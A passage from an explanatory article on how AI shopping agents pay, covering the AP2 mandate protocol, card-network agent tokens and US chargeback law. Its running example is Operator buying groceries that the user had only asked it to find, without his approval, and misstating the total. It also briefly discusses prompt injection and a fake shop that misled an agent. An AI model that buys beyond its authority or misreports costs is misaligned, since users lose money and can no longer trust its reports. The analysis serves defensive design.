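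6. The shop checks that the goods match the mandate. Its payment processor checks the payment and charges the card, and both return signed receipts.

If the shop had raised the price to $201, the check in step 5 would have failed and the agent would have received no token. Text on the shop's page could not change this result, because ordinary code compares the numbers. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also forbids a language model from running the approval screen. The designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker.

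The process is shorter when the user is present. The agent prepares the order, and the user approves the finished checkout instead of a set of limits. Older descriptions of AP2 call the permission with limits an intent mandate and the approval of a finished order a cart mandate.

Either version would have blocked the egg purchase if Instacart had required a mandate for orders from agents. Fowler was away and had approved nothing, so Operator would have had no mandate to present. If he had been at his desk, he would have seen the $31.43 total from the shop's signed checkout instead of Operator's mistaken $19.68.

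### What a mandate lets through

A spending cap limits the loss but doesn't prevent a bad purchase. If Fowler had signed a mandate for a dozen eggs at up to $35, the $31.43 order would have passed every check. A $10 cap would have blocked that order, but it would probably also have blocked a $5.99 carton once the shop had added delivery and fees.

The agent also writes the mandate. AP2 doesn't specify how the agent works out what the user wants, so an agent that misread Fowler's "find" as "buy" could have drafted a mandate to buy eggs. Fowler could have noticed the mistake on the approval screen, but people who see many such screens tend to stop reading them.

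The signature may not be the user's own, because AP2 allows a trusted company that provides the agent to sign with its own key after the user has approved. The shop then has proof that the company vouches for the approval, but must trust the company's approval screen. The same company may also run the agent and hold the card details.

Repeat orders are another weak point, because an agent under attack might use one $200 mandate for two $199 orders. Under AP2, the agent is not supposed to sign a second order until it has a receipt rejecting the first. The card company and payment processor are allowed to refuse overlapping orders but not required to. If neither does, the user could pay $398 despite a $200 cap. For regular shopping, the user can instead set a total budget, but this works only if someone keeps a running total.

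The cap's unit could also cause mistakes. AP2 defines the cap as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50, evidently meaning dollars. A programmer who copied the example could create a cap of about one dollar. Reading the 20,000 in the sneaker mandate as dollars instead of cents would make the cap useless.

A shop that isn't sure it can meet the user's conditions can send the order back for approval, for example if the user asked for "two tickets near the stage" and the agent chose seats at the side. This is useful, but a fake shop like the one that fooled Comet would have no reason to do it. The mandate's list of permitted sellers matters more there, because a mandate naming the real Walmart site would not work at an imitation.

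### Where mandates are in use

AP2 is now in a consumer product. *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 17 November 2026 that Gemini could pay through AP2 with Visa and Mastercard tokens, with payments starting in the US. Newsroom America reported that Google's announcement also promised spending caps. *Google Wallet adds Agents for Gemini purchases, starting with US profiles* (Rao and AssembleDebug, 2026) describes a new page where users can review what Gemini has bought for them. The page helps users spot unwanted orders but doesn't prevent them.

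Gemini can also sign in to websites with the user's stored passwords, according to Rijo. If the user's account with a shop has a saved card, the agent might be able to pay there without a mandate, as Operator did. Google's rules for asking the user would then be the main protection.

Few shops seem ready for agents that use dedicated checkouts. *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) reported in September that just 26 sites had adopted the Universal Commerce Protocol. Google has kept adding shops to its own products since then. *Google AI Mode and Gemini Direct Checkout Launches in Canada* (Quintet, 2026) lists lululemon, Shoppers Drug Mart, Simons and some Shopify merchants among the shops where Canadians can buy inside Gemini with Google Pay.

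The protocol is still changing. In April 2026 Google gave it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for secure sign-in. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* introduced the version that allows purchases while the user is absent. PYMNTS reported that a FIDO working group will review the protocol and develop it further. Shops that adopt it now may therefore have to adapt to a later version.

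### What Visa and Mastercard add

Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay, both announced in April 2025, give an agent a token to use in place of the card number. The card network can cancel the token without replacing the card, and it can tell that a payment came from an agent.

Mastercard wants shopping agents to pay with tokens for the customer's chosen card, which also preserves the customer's rewards. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reported in October that merchants and payment processors were still preparing for such purchases. Mastercard has also worked with Google on Verifiable Intent, a tamper-proof log of what the user authorised the agent to do, which comes closer to proof of consent than a token does. Mastercard has given Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance.

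Visa launched a new version of Visa CLI, its wallet for AI agents, in November. It uses payment credentials to verify agents, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026). Verification can show a shop that an agent is genuine, but Operator was genuine too when it bought Fowler's eggs. To block that purchase, a scheme would also have to check whether Fowler wanted the eggs.

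Companies involved in a payment don't routinely share information today about what the consumer authorised an agent to do. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, is working on a framework that would let them see this, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

None of these schemes would have helped on Instacart unless Operator had been using one. It used the ordinary checkout and a card already on the account, so the purchase probably registered on the network as a normal one by Fowler.

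Ordinary card controls work even there, because the bank applies them however the order was placed. Some banks let customers create a virtual card number with a spending limit. A $10 limit on the card saved with Instacart would have blocked the eggs, but a $100 limit would not have. A bank can also ask the customer to approve a payment in its app, though it may do so only when the payment looks suspicious, and a grocery order from a familiar account rarely does. If the bank emails a code instead, an agent with access to the inbox might be able to enter it. Fowler's bank alerted him to the order, but the alert couldn't stop it.

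### Getting the money back

After an unwanted order, the customer should first try to cancel it with the shop, since that may solve the problem at no cost. Speed matters most for groceries, which may be sent out within minutes. If it's too late to cancel, the customer can ask the shop for a refund, and then the agent's maker. Neither has to agree just because the agent ordered without confirmation. The shop received what looked like a valid order, and makers may put the responsibility on users, as Google's terms do.

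The next step is to dispute the charge with the bank. US law treats credit and debit cards differently. Regulation Z, the federal rule for credit cards, limits a customer's liability for unauthorised use to $50. A charge counts as unauthorised only if the person who made it had no real or apparent authority and the customer received no benefit. Operator arguably had apparent authority to act for Fowler, and the eggs arrived at his door, so he could have trouble meeting either condition.

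Regulation E, which covers debit cards and bank transfers, gives less protection to people who share access. It doesn't treat a transfer as unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it a card, code or other means of access, unless the customer has told the bank that the person no longer has permission. The official commentary applies this rule even when the person exceeds their instructions, so if you lend your debit card to a cousin to buy milk and the cousin buys a television, you are fully liable for the television.

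Neither rule clearly covers an AI agent, because both define a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and Operator is neither. A bank could argue that the customer made the purchase with a faulty tool. The customer could reply that OpenAI, which is an organisation, ran the tool and had no permission to buy. Signing an agent in to a shop also may or may not count as giving it access to the bank account behind the saved card. A customer can reduce the risk by promptly telling the bank that the agent has no permission to spend, signing the agent out of the shop and removing the card.

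Fowler's better option would be to dispute the goods as a billing error under Regulation Z. The rule covers goods that neither the customer nor the customer's "designated agent" accepted. A bank might argue that Operator was his designated agent. But placing an order isn't the same as accepting the delivery, though Fowler would weaken his case by eating the eggs.

The customer has to write to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge, and can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime. The issuer must settle the dispute within two billing cycles and no more than 90 days. Regulation Z separately lets customers withhold payment over a dispute with a shop, but generally only for purchases over $50, so the eggs did not qualify.

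Regulation E's procedure for correcting errors doesn't cover goods the customer never accepted, so someone who paid by debit card would have to rely on the shop or the card network's own dispute process. A credit card is therefore safer for anyone who lets an agent shop.

Whichever card they use, customers need evidence of what they asked for. AP2's mandates and receipts could show what the user approved and what the shop sold, but the protocol leaves others to decide how to use them in a dispute. Without them, the customer may have only a chat log that the bank can't connect to the charge. The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents acting for users under documented, limited authority to keep real-time records of their actions. Luitel points out that the bill wouldn't expressly require anyone to link those records to those held by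 shops and payment companies.
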